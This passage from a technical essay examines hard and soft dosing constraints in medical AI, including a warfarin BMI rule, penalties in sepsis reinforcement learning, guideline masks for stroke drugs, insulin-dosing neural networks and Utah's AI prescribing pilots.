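| No Low dose for anybody | 1,200 | 750 | 400 | −7.9 points |
| No High dose with amiodarone | 50 | 5 | 30 | +0.57 points |

The BMI rule lowers accuracy only slightly here because Medium is right almost as often as Low for the patients it affects. The figures are invented, but they show how a rule can change 5% of all doses and still produce a gap like the one Sun and Tsiourvas found.

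The ban on Low reduces accuracy substantially because many patients need that dose. *Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference in Online Decision Making with High-dimensional Covariates* (2024) puts their share at 33%, so this rule would lower even a perfect policy's accuracy from 100% to 67%.

The amiodarone rule improves accuracy because the policy was usually wrong where the rule overrides it. Amiodarone slows the breakdown of warfarin, so patients who take both tend to need less warfarin. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* reports only 220 amiodarone users among 4,798 patients in the consortium's data. A network could easily fail to learn the interaction from so few records, and a written rule would supply it.

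Both formulas assume that nobody else's dose changes. This is exactly true if a programmer adds the output penalty to a network that has finished training. Sun and Tsiourvas trained the network with the rule separately from the one without it, so part of their gap may come from patients with a BMI of 30 or less, to whom the rule does not apply.

### Why the simulated records matter

The simulated doctors rarely gave Low doses to heavy patients. The average height and weight in the consortium's data give an average BMI of about 28. If the standard deviation is 6, the chance of a Low dose was 23% at a BMI of 30, 9% at a BMI of 34 and 1.6% at a BMI of 40. The training data therefore included few obese patients who had received Low, whether or not it was the right dose for them. The network's predictions for obese patients on Low came mostly from lighter patients with similar genes.

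Real doctors adjust the dose until the INR settles, so an obese patient who needs Low eventually gets it, and the success is recorded. A network trained on such records could learn to recognise these patients. Its Low recommendations would then be right more often, so overriding them would reduce accuracy more. The simulation may therefore understate how much accuracy would be lost by enforcing the BMI rule in a hospital.

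If Sun and Tsiourvas deleted the records that break the rule, as they recommend, the two networks in the comparison differed in their training data as well as in the rule.

The simulation does not affect the scoring, because the test compares each prescription with the patient's real stable dose.

### Overdoses and underdoses count the same

The BMI rule only raises doses, so it replaces some underdoses, which risk clots, with overdoses, which risk bleeding. Prescription accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it counts every wrong dose group as one error.

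In the invented example, 100 of the 220 patients need Low, 93 need Medium and 27 need High. Without the rule, they all get Low, which is right for 100 patients and too little for 120. With the rule, they all get Medium, which is right for 93 patients, too much for 100 and too little for 27. The number of correct doses falls by only seven, although 193 patients have moved from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

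Xiao tried a score that counts an error of two dose groups twice. Under that score, the BMI rule in this example becomes beneficial, because it no longer gives Low to patients who need High. Other weights change the answer again:

| How errors count | Total without the rule | Total with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrong dose group counts 1 | 120 | 127 |
| An error of two dose groups counts 2 | 147 | 127 |
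| An overdose counts 2, an underdose 1 | 120 | 227 |
| An underdose counts 2, an overdose 1 | 240 | 154 |

If the size of the error is ignored, the rule does net harm whenever an overdose is more than 0.93 times as bad as an underdose. A hospital would have to agree on these weights with its clinicians before it could measure a rule's net effect. The weights also affect training, because the network learns to predict the same right-or-wrong score. When Xiao trained a simple learning method with the score that counts large errors twice, the method's accuracy rose slightly.

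### What soft penalties achieve in sepsis treatment

Soft penalties, unlike the output penalty, remove only some violations. Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy, with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The penalties removed 1,150 of the original policy's hazardous decisions, or only 6%. The retrained policy still recommended something hazardous at 1.9% of decision points, compared with 2.2% for the clinicians.

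The effect may be small because the AI Clinician sorts patients into a fixed set of states and treats everyone in a state alike. If a state contains patients on both sides of a blood-pressure threshold, no penalty can make the policy treat them differently. A hard rule that checks each patient's blood pressure does not have this problem.

Festor and colleagues used the records to estimate a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. They conclude that the safety constraints did not substantially impair the policy, but caution that each estimate depends on the reward used to compute it. Only the retrained policy's reward includes the new penalties.

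The penalties alone could explain the whole drop. An average of 0.32 hazardous decisions per patient, at 30 points each, lowers the value by 9.5 points with no extra deaths, if later penalties count in full. At a rate of 1.9%, patients average that many hazardous decisions after about 17 decisions. That takes just under three days at one decision every four hours, a common interval in this research. The fall from 99.5 to 90 therefore doesn't measure lost survival. Festor and colleagues would have to score both policies on survival alone to measure that.

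A more recent study comes closer to a fair comparison. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, trained sepsis policies with and without a penalty for breaking treatment guidelines, such as giving high-dose vasopressors before enough fluid. The penalty aimed to keep violations to 10% of decisions on average. It was part of the training loss and not of the reward, so the values with and without it should be comparable. The reward was 1 if the patient survived and −1 if not:

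| Policy | Guideline violations | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Measurements only, no penalty | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Measurements only, with penalty | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Full method, no penalty | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Full method, with penalty | 5.3% | 0.662 |

The full method also uses clinical notes and the pattern of missing measurements. Its penalty cut violations by 60% and lowered the policy's estimated value by 0.017, about a ninth of its advantage over the clinicians. Survival and death are 2 points apart on the value scale, so this is equivalent to survival falling by roughly 0.9 percentage points. These values are estimated from past records, and Liang and colleagues describe such estimates as observational evidence, not proof of clinical benefit.

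Without the penalty, both learned policies broke the guidelines more often than the clinicians did. With it, the better policy still broke them at 5.3% of decisions, or about once per patient treated for the full 72 hours of the study (18 decisions). *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that limits on average cost may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that clinical systems may need guardrails on individual actions.

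Limits can also appear to improve outcomes. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, trained sepsis policies with and without limits on how often a patient's blood oxygen or urine output would fall too low. Both policies had to stay close to situations and treatments in the records. Estimated mortality was 1.4% with the limits and 2.3% without them, compared with 6.3% under the doctors' treatment. The spread over five runs was about half a percentage point for each policy. As in the other sepsis studies, nobody treated a patient with these policies.

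These limits applied to predicted effects rather than doses. When Yan and colleagues dropped the requirement to stay close to the records, the policy with the limits almost never agreed with the doctors. Its fluid doses scored 76 times as high as the doctors' on the study's measure of how much treatment changes from one step to the next. A cap on the dose itself would at least have bounded those doses.

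### Adding the rule during or after training

Including the rule during training should matter little for a single choice of dose, because the rule has almost no influence on P-ReLU's predictions. A very small network could be an exception. If the developer deletes the records that break the rule, the network's few hidden units can fit something other than the outcomes of forbidden doses.

When treatment takes several steps, a policy trained without the rule may choose a first step that works best only with a later dose the rule forbids. Suppose a patient can start on plan A or plan B. Plan A gives a 90% chance of survival if a high dose follows and 70% if a medium dose follows. Plan B gives 85% with a medium dose. A policy trained without the rule chooses plan A and then the high dose. If the hospital bans the high dose after training, the policy still starts with plan A, and survival falls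 by 20 points to 70%. A policy trained with the ban chooses plan B, so survival falls by only 5 points to 85%.

The upper limit q does not hold here either. A rule that changes 2% of decisions can affect far more than 2% of patients, because the policy makes many decisions for each patient and every changed dose alters the patient's later condition.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a hard rule during training with a soft penalty, using machines rather than patients. A program was trained to control a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small drone while waiting as long as possible between control actions. In one version, a hard override blocked unsafe choices during training, and the program never broke the safety condition. In the other, a soft penalty for breaking the condition replaced the override. With the penalty, the best saved version for the drone broke the condition up to 35.4%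 of the time, and waiting times on the three tasks were 21% to 52% shorter. The soft penalty was therefore worse for both safety and performance, apparently because it made the program hedge.

The penalty was also unreliable. At the end of training, the program broke the condition on the pendulum task 43% of the time on average. The standard deviation between runs was 49 percentage points, so some runs must have broken it almost never and others almost always.

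Neither this comparison nor the one by Sun and Tsiourvas includes a policy that gets its hard rule only after training. MIP-DQN does add its rules after training, but its tests had no matching run without them. A hospital could fill this gap on its own data by scoring three policies on the same test patients: the trained policy without the rule, the same policy with the rule added, and a policy retrained with the rule. The drop from the first score to the second is the accuracy lost directly to the rule, and any improvement from the second to the third is the part of that loss that retraining can recover. Repeating all three over the same set of random starting weights would show whether a gap as small as 0.15 points is real.

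## Hard dosing rules in medical practice

A rule that nobody can override makes patients safer if the dose it forbids is wrong for almost everyone it covers. By that test, the BMI rule that Sun and Tsiourvas imposed on their warfarin network would be a poor one for a hospital. It forbids a Low dose (21 mg a week or less) for every patient with a BMI above 30, and a sizeable minority of those patients probably need that dose.

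### An average turned into a rule

To demonstrate their method, Sun and Tsiourvas derived the rule from a published formula for the average dose, 12.34 + 0.69 × BMI mg a week. The formula gives 33 mg at a BMI of 30, and the dose rises steadily by 0.69 mg per BMI point, with no jump at 30. Used alone, the formula would give a Medium dose at every BMI from about 13 to 53, which covers nearly every adult.

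Body size affects the warfarin dose. Alshammari, Altuwayjiri and colleagues (2020), in *Warfarin Dosing Requirement According to Body Mass Index*, studied 301 patients on stable treatment. Obese patients took an average of 32.2 mg a week, compared with 27.4 mg for patients of normal weight and 26.8 mg for overweight patients. The review *Impact of Obesity on Atrial Fibrillation Pathogenesis and Treatment Options* cites a meta-analysis in which obese patients appeared to benefit from 30% to 50% more warfarin. It adds that obese patients take longer to reach the target INR. These findings are a good reason to give the network BMI as an input.

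A difference in average dose between groups is a weak reason to forbid a dose. In the study by Alshammari and colleagues, the standard deviation of the dose among obese patients was 15.2 mg, about three times the difference between the groups. If the obese patients' doses follow a bell curve, or a skewed curve with the same mean and spread, about 23% of them needed 21 mg or less. That share is an estimate from the mean and standard deviation, not a count of patients, but even half of it would be a lot of exceptions.

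Genes explain many of the exceptions. The FDA's warfarin label lists expected maintenance doses for combinations of VKORC1 and CYP2C9 variants. A patient with two copies of the VKORC1 A variant and one copy of CYP2C9*3 is expected to need 0.5 to 2 mg a day, or 3.5 to 14 mg a week. If this patient has a BMI of 35, the average formula gives 36.5 mg a week. The BMI rule then requires more than 21 mg a week, which is more than one and a half times the top of the label's range. The common starting dose of 35 mg a week would be two and a half times the top of the range.

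The constrained tree that Sun and Tsiourvas printed mistakenly favours BMI over the gene, which is the more informative feature. Above a BMI of 30, M is much larger than the gene term, so the penalty overrides the gene's effect.

The formula can also be inaccurate in other populations. In *The impact of non-genetic and genetic factors on a stable warfarin dose*, a study of 250 Thai patients, the average BMI was 24.2 and the average dose was 22.3 mg a week. The formula gives 29 mg for that BMI, which is 30% too high. A ban on Low doses would probably be wrong for more patients there than in a population with higher average doses.

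A modeller could narrow the rule by adding conditions, for example "BMI above 30, no VKORC1 A/A and no CYP2C9*3". P-ReLU accepts rules of this form, with one extra inequality per gene. But old age, liver disease and interacting drugs also lower the dose, and each would need its own exception. It seems simpler to drop the rule and let the network weigh BMI against the other factors.

### Averages, precautions and contraindications

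Clinical knowledge often reaches a modeller as a flat sentence, such as "obese patients need more warfarin" or "do not combine these drugs". Before turning the sentence into a constraint, the modeller has to find out how often the forbidden choice is right:

| Type of statement | Example | How often the forbidden choice is right | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Heavier patients need more warfarin | Often | An input to the network |
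| Precaution | Avoid a certain antibiotic with warfarin | Sometimes | A block that a clinician can lift |
| Contraindication | Do not give a drug to a patient with a severe allergy to it | Almost never | A hard rule |

A drug combination can carry a strong warning and still be the best option for a patient who has run out of alternatives, so a guideline's wording does not determine which row applies.

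### A near hard stop on warfarin and an antibiotic

Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, can cause serious bleeding by strengthening the effect of warfarin. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert against ordering the two together in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert was a "nearly hard stop", which clinicians could override only with difficulty.

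The alert changed prescribing a great deal. Clinicians who received it did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group.

The investigators nevertheless stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, describes these delays as clinically important and reports that the patients needed immediate treatment.

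There were four delays in 194 alerts, or about one in fifty. We can't judge whether that is too many without knowing how many bleeds the alert prevented, and the trial measured orders rather than bleeds. The alert also failed to stop clinicians from reordering the drug in 43% of cases, though some of those orders were presumably justified.

Almost all the studies in the same review found that alerts improved prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' outcomes found a benefit there too. The review calls one study of dose adjustment for kidney disease particularly convincing. The other harmful case was in cardiac surgery, where surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment. In both harmful cases, the alert stopped or shortened a treatment that some patients needed.

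### Overrides

The main argument for overrides is that a prescriber may know something the rule does not cover. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* examined four months of dispensing records for all of Sweden. Prescribers largely avoided giving warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, but they rarely avoided giving it with the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole. They may not have known about the interaction, or they may have known, judged the antibiotic necessary, and tested the INR more often. A hard block would stop both the mistaken prescriptions and the considered ones.

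Overrides let the errors back in. Physicians who see frequent alerts get used to dismissing them, and Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that the number of alerts leads physicians to override important ones as well as trivial ones. Advisory alerts also leave many errors in place. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts shown to pharmacists, describes a randomised trial in which 49% of the targeted prescriptions were inappropriate without the alert and 33% with it.

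Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how well 38 intensive-care physicians catch bad doses from an AI system. The physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a screen of supposed AI recommendations for sepsis. Each saw six patients, four with safe recommendations and two with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses if the system were about to give them automatically, but they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

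These two rates allow a rough comparison between a hard rule and a rule with an override. Take the recommendations that a rule would block, and let e be the share of them that are right for the patient. Let B be the harm of blocking a right dose and P the harm of permitting a wrong one. A hard rule causes an average harm of eB. With an override, suppose clinicians let through a share t of the right doses and a share w of the wrong ones. The average harm is then e(1 − t)B + (1 − e)wP, which is lower than eB when

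$$\frac{B}{P} > \frac{w}{t}\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

The simulation suggests t = 0.71 and w = 0.17. The threshold then depends only on how common the exceptions are:

| Rule | Share of blocked doses that are right | An override is better if blocking a right dose is at least this many times as bad as permitting a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| BMI rule for warfarin | 23% | 0.8 |
| Warfarin with the antibiotic | 2% | 12 |
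| A near-absolute contraindication (invented figure) | 0.1% | 239 |

For the BMI rule, an override is better even if wrongly blocking a dose does slightly less harm than wrongly permitting one. The 23% is probably also too low, because when a network recommends Low to an obese patient, it is usually because of something else about the patient, such as their genes. For a contraindication with one exception in a thousand, almost nothing justifies an override.

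The table's accuracy depends on the two rates from the simulation, which may overstate how well clinicians catch unsafe doses. The unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had no time pressure, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe, which would help keep them alert. Clinicians would miss a larger share in a hospital where a bad dose appears once a month. When the physicians in the simulation saw an unsafe dose, they also did not recheck the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong with it.

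A hard rule can prevent the network from ever recommending a forbidden dose while still letting a clinician who has a reason to prescribe that dose order it in the usual way. The alert in the warfarin trial delayed treatment because it restricted the clinicians themselves. A system that prescribes without a clinician needs a rule for handing the patient over to one.

### Guideline masks in a stroke registry

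Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, gives an example of hard rules in a large clinical dataset. Rhee used a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients to train policies that choose drugs to prevent further clots. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. For each patient, the policy chooses twice, in the acute phase and at discharge, from six options such as two antiplatelet drugs, or an anticoagulant with a statin.

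The rules are masks that remove options before the policy chooses. Four of them were active:

- After a history of atrial fibrillation, no treatment with antiplatelet drugs alone.
- With fewer than 50,000 platelets per microlitre of blood, no antiplatelet drugs.
- With bleeding in the brain or a creatinine above 3.0 mg/dL, no anticoagulants.
- Within 24 hours of clot-dissolving treatment, no drugs of either type.

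Rhee wrote two more rules, one against statins in liver disease and one against drugs to which the patient is allergic. The allergy rule is the closest of the six to an absolute contraindication. Neither rule could have any effect, because the registry has no columns for liver disease or allergies.

The masks are worth having because the learned policy broke an active rule in 6% of its choices, even though it had learned from hospitals that mostly follow the guidelines. The masks corrected every violation.

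The active masks are cruder than the guidelines they are based on. The registry's flag for bleeding in the brain does not distinguish a few small spots from a large haemorrhage, so the mask treats both alike. The masks use creatinine in place of a better measure of kidney function that is not always recorded. The platelet rule removes antiplatelet drugs but leaves anticoagulants available, although they also cause bleeding. A 24-hour rule is also hard to apply in a model whose second decision comes at discharge.

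If the masks remove every option, the program defaults to a conservative treatment. This is better than P-ReLU, which would prescribe whichever forbidden treatment has the lowest output, but a person should make this decision. For example, if a patient has atrial fibrillation and a creatinine of 3.5, the first mask removes treatment with antiplatelet drugs alone and the third removes anticoagulants, which apparently leaves only the conservative option. This patient is at high risk of another stroke, yet the masks alone determine the treatment, with no input from the policy.

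Rhee concludes that the policy is not fit for deployment, partly because it has no demonstrated benefit, a problem that no mask could fix. Its apparent advantage over the doctors was initially 0.0101 on the study's scale, with a p-value of 0.0002. But the outcome was disability after three months, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee therefore trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcomes from the data at admission, and scored the policy only on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage shrank to 0.0025, which is indistinguishable from zero and amounts to 1.5% of one point on the seven-point disability scale.

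There was little room for improvement because more than 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation already received an anticoagulant. The registry also records little change over time, as about 98% of the features are the same at both decisions. Yet safe use of these drugs requires repeated measurements of INR, platelets and haemoglobin. Rhee regards continuous monitoring data as a precondition for clinical use.

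### Neural networks that dose insulin

Neural networks have already set insulin doses for people in small trials of the artificial pancreas, a device that combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that sets the insulin rate every five minutes. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the University of Virginia trained a ReLU network to imitate its existing program. That program solves an optimisation problem at each step, which takes too much computation for the chip in a small pump, whereas the network needs only a forward pass.

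The original optimisation problem has two hard limits and one soft limit. The infusion rate must stay between 0 and 1,000 mU/min, and it may change by at most 50 mU/min from one step to the next. The soft limit is a penalty on plans in which predicted glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, which is 50 mg/dL under the target of 120.

It makes sense for the glucose limit to be soft, because a pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered. If a patient's glucose is already heading below 70, no permitted rate will prevent it, and a hard limit would leave the solver with no feasible solution. The pump can always meet limits on the dose itself, so they do not have this problem.

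The network learned these limits by example, from about 1.3 billion decisions in simulated patients. Training minimised the average squared difference from the original program's output, which makes large violations unlikely but does not rule them out. Some networks of this type end with a projection step that moves the output to the nearest permitted value. Castillo and colleagues describe their network as about 36 small matrix multiplications, and it does not appear to include a projection step. The fixed limits they document therefore belong to the program the network imitates. A pump could impose the dose limits on the network's output with a line or two of code.

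Two trials have tested such networks in people with type 1 diabetes. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes the first, of the "Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas". Its participants stayed in a hotel and used the network and the original algorithm for 20 hours each. The second, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), compared a system called AIDANET with the patients' usual care at home:

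| Trial | Participants | Time on the network | Glucose in target range, network | Glucose in target range, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | 15 adults | 20 hours | 86% | 87% (original algorithm) |
| AIDANET | 6 adults | 7 days | 66.4% | 63.3% (usual care) |

AIDANET users spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 0.9% under usual care, and had no serious adverse events. The trial had only six participants, so neither result is strong evidence, and the investigators call for larger trials.

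A comparison of the network's commands with those of the algorithm it replaced is more useful for judging the limits. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, 99% of the commands differed by less than 0.032 units of insulin. None differed when glucose was below 70, which is when extra insulin is most dangerous. At one command every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three commands a day, and the review does not give the largest difference among them. The results also cover only the situations that six people encountered in a week.

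Hard dose limits matter more when the network makes decisions on its own. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a system in which a network detects from glucose readings that the patient has eaten, and then doses for the meal. It detected 83.3% of meals, after about 26 minutes on average, but 16.6% of its detections were false. A cap on each automatic dose limits the harm from a false detection without anyone having to predict when one will occur.

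### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2025 Utah began to let AI systems prescribe within narrow limits. The state can suspend its rules for a company for up to a year at a time while it collects evidence. One such company is Nolla Health, whose app treats acne. Bruce (2026) reported the approval in October 2026 in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can only choose from a set of approved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne.

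*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which physician review loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

The short list is the simplest type of hard constraint because the system cannot prescribe a drug that is not on it. The system can still choose the wrong drug from the list or treat another rash as acne. Nolla reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. If that rate holds, physicians in the second stage would disagree with up to 20 of the first 500 prescriptions after the system had issued them. That may be acceptable for skin creams but would not be for warfarin.

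A second company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Its contract with Utah, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), forbids it to start a drug, change a treatment or renew anything not on an attached list. The system also has to look up the patient's latest prescription. If the dose there differs from the one on the patient's bottle, the case goes to a clinician.

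The same office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every agreement defines conditions under which the system must stop and hand the patient to a person, such as conflicting information or signs that the illness is getting worse. Companies must treat a handover as correct behaviour, and the agreements are meant to ensure that they gain nothing by making fewer handovers. When the rules permit no treatment, a handover is better than either P-ReLU's lowest output or the stroke policy's conservative default.

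The office has also tightened Doctronic's terms. It removed two drugs from the list, the sedative butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. Doctronic could originally leave the first stage after 250 renewals in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of drugs, followed by the office's approval. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* adds that physicians then check a random sample of about 10%.

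The change matters statistically. If physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If those 250 renewals were spread over many types of drug, they would provide almost no evidence about any one type.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a fair defence of the first stage, but it does not address the later stages, in which a physician reviews prescriptions only after they have gone out. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate"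 risk to patients.

### What regulators require

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether FDA had to review it before the pilot began. Utah says its agreements do not affect FDA's authority, but that does not answer her question.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a device. One condition is that the software advises health professionals who can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves. A network that prescribes directly to patients would not seem to qualify, but one that advises doctors might. Written rules would help it meet this condition, since a doctor can quickly check a rule such as "creatinine above 3.0" but cannot check a few hundred weights.

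Two European laws bear on the choice between hard rules and alerts. The Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires manufacturers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and instructions. By that order, a network that cannot output a dangerous dose is preferable to one that outputs it with a warning. The AI Act (2024) requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. A system can meet both requirements if the manufacturer limits the doses the network can recommend and the doctor remains free to prescribe a different dose.

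### What big-M constraints would add

None of these systems is described as using big-M constraints, and most do not need them. The stroke policy chooses from six options and Nolla's system from a short list. The patient's data are known in both cases, so a few lines of code can remove the forbidden options. Adding M to those options' scores would give the same prescriptions, as long as at least one permitted option remained.

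The insulin network is a better candidate, because observing six people for a week cannot establish what it does in every state. A developer could encode its weights with big-M constraints and use a solver to search for any state with glucose below 70 in which the network delivers more than a chosen rate. Castillo and colleagues' network has only about eight inputs and 384 hidden units, twice as many units as the verified vancomycin network. The main difficulty is that these units are spread over 24 layers. Simple bounds get looser with every layer, so computing tight ones would probably take a long time. Clipping the output is a much easier and equally safe way to cap the rate itself.

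Drug interactions are the other place where a solver could help. The near hard stop told clinicians what they could not order and left them to find an alternative. A model that chooses the antibiotic and the warfarin dose together could propose one. Let b be 1 if the patient gets trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, D the patient's usual weekly warfarin dose, d the dose during treatment and n the number of INR tests a week. With invented figures, a hospital might require

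$$d \le 0.75D + 0.25D\,(1-b), \qquad n \ge 2b.$$

Here M is 0.25D. The solver can choose another antibiotic and leave the warfarin dose unchanged, or keep this one, cut the warfarin dose by a quarter and require two tests a week. For a patient who is allergic to the other antibiotics, only the second plan is possible, and the clinician gets it at once instead of a refusal. To rank the plans, the model would need reliable predictions of infection and bleeding under each. The Swedish records suggest that many patients have received both drugs, so the initial data for these predictions may already exist.
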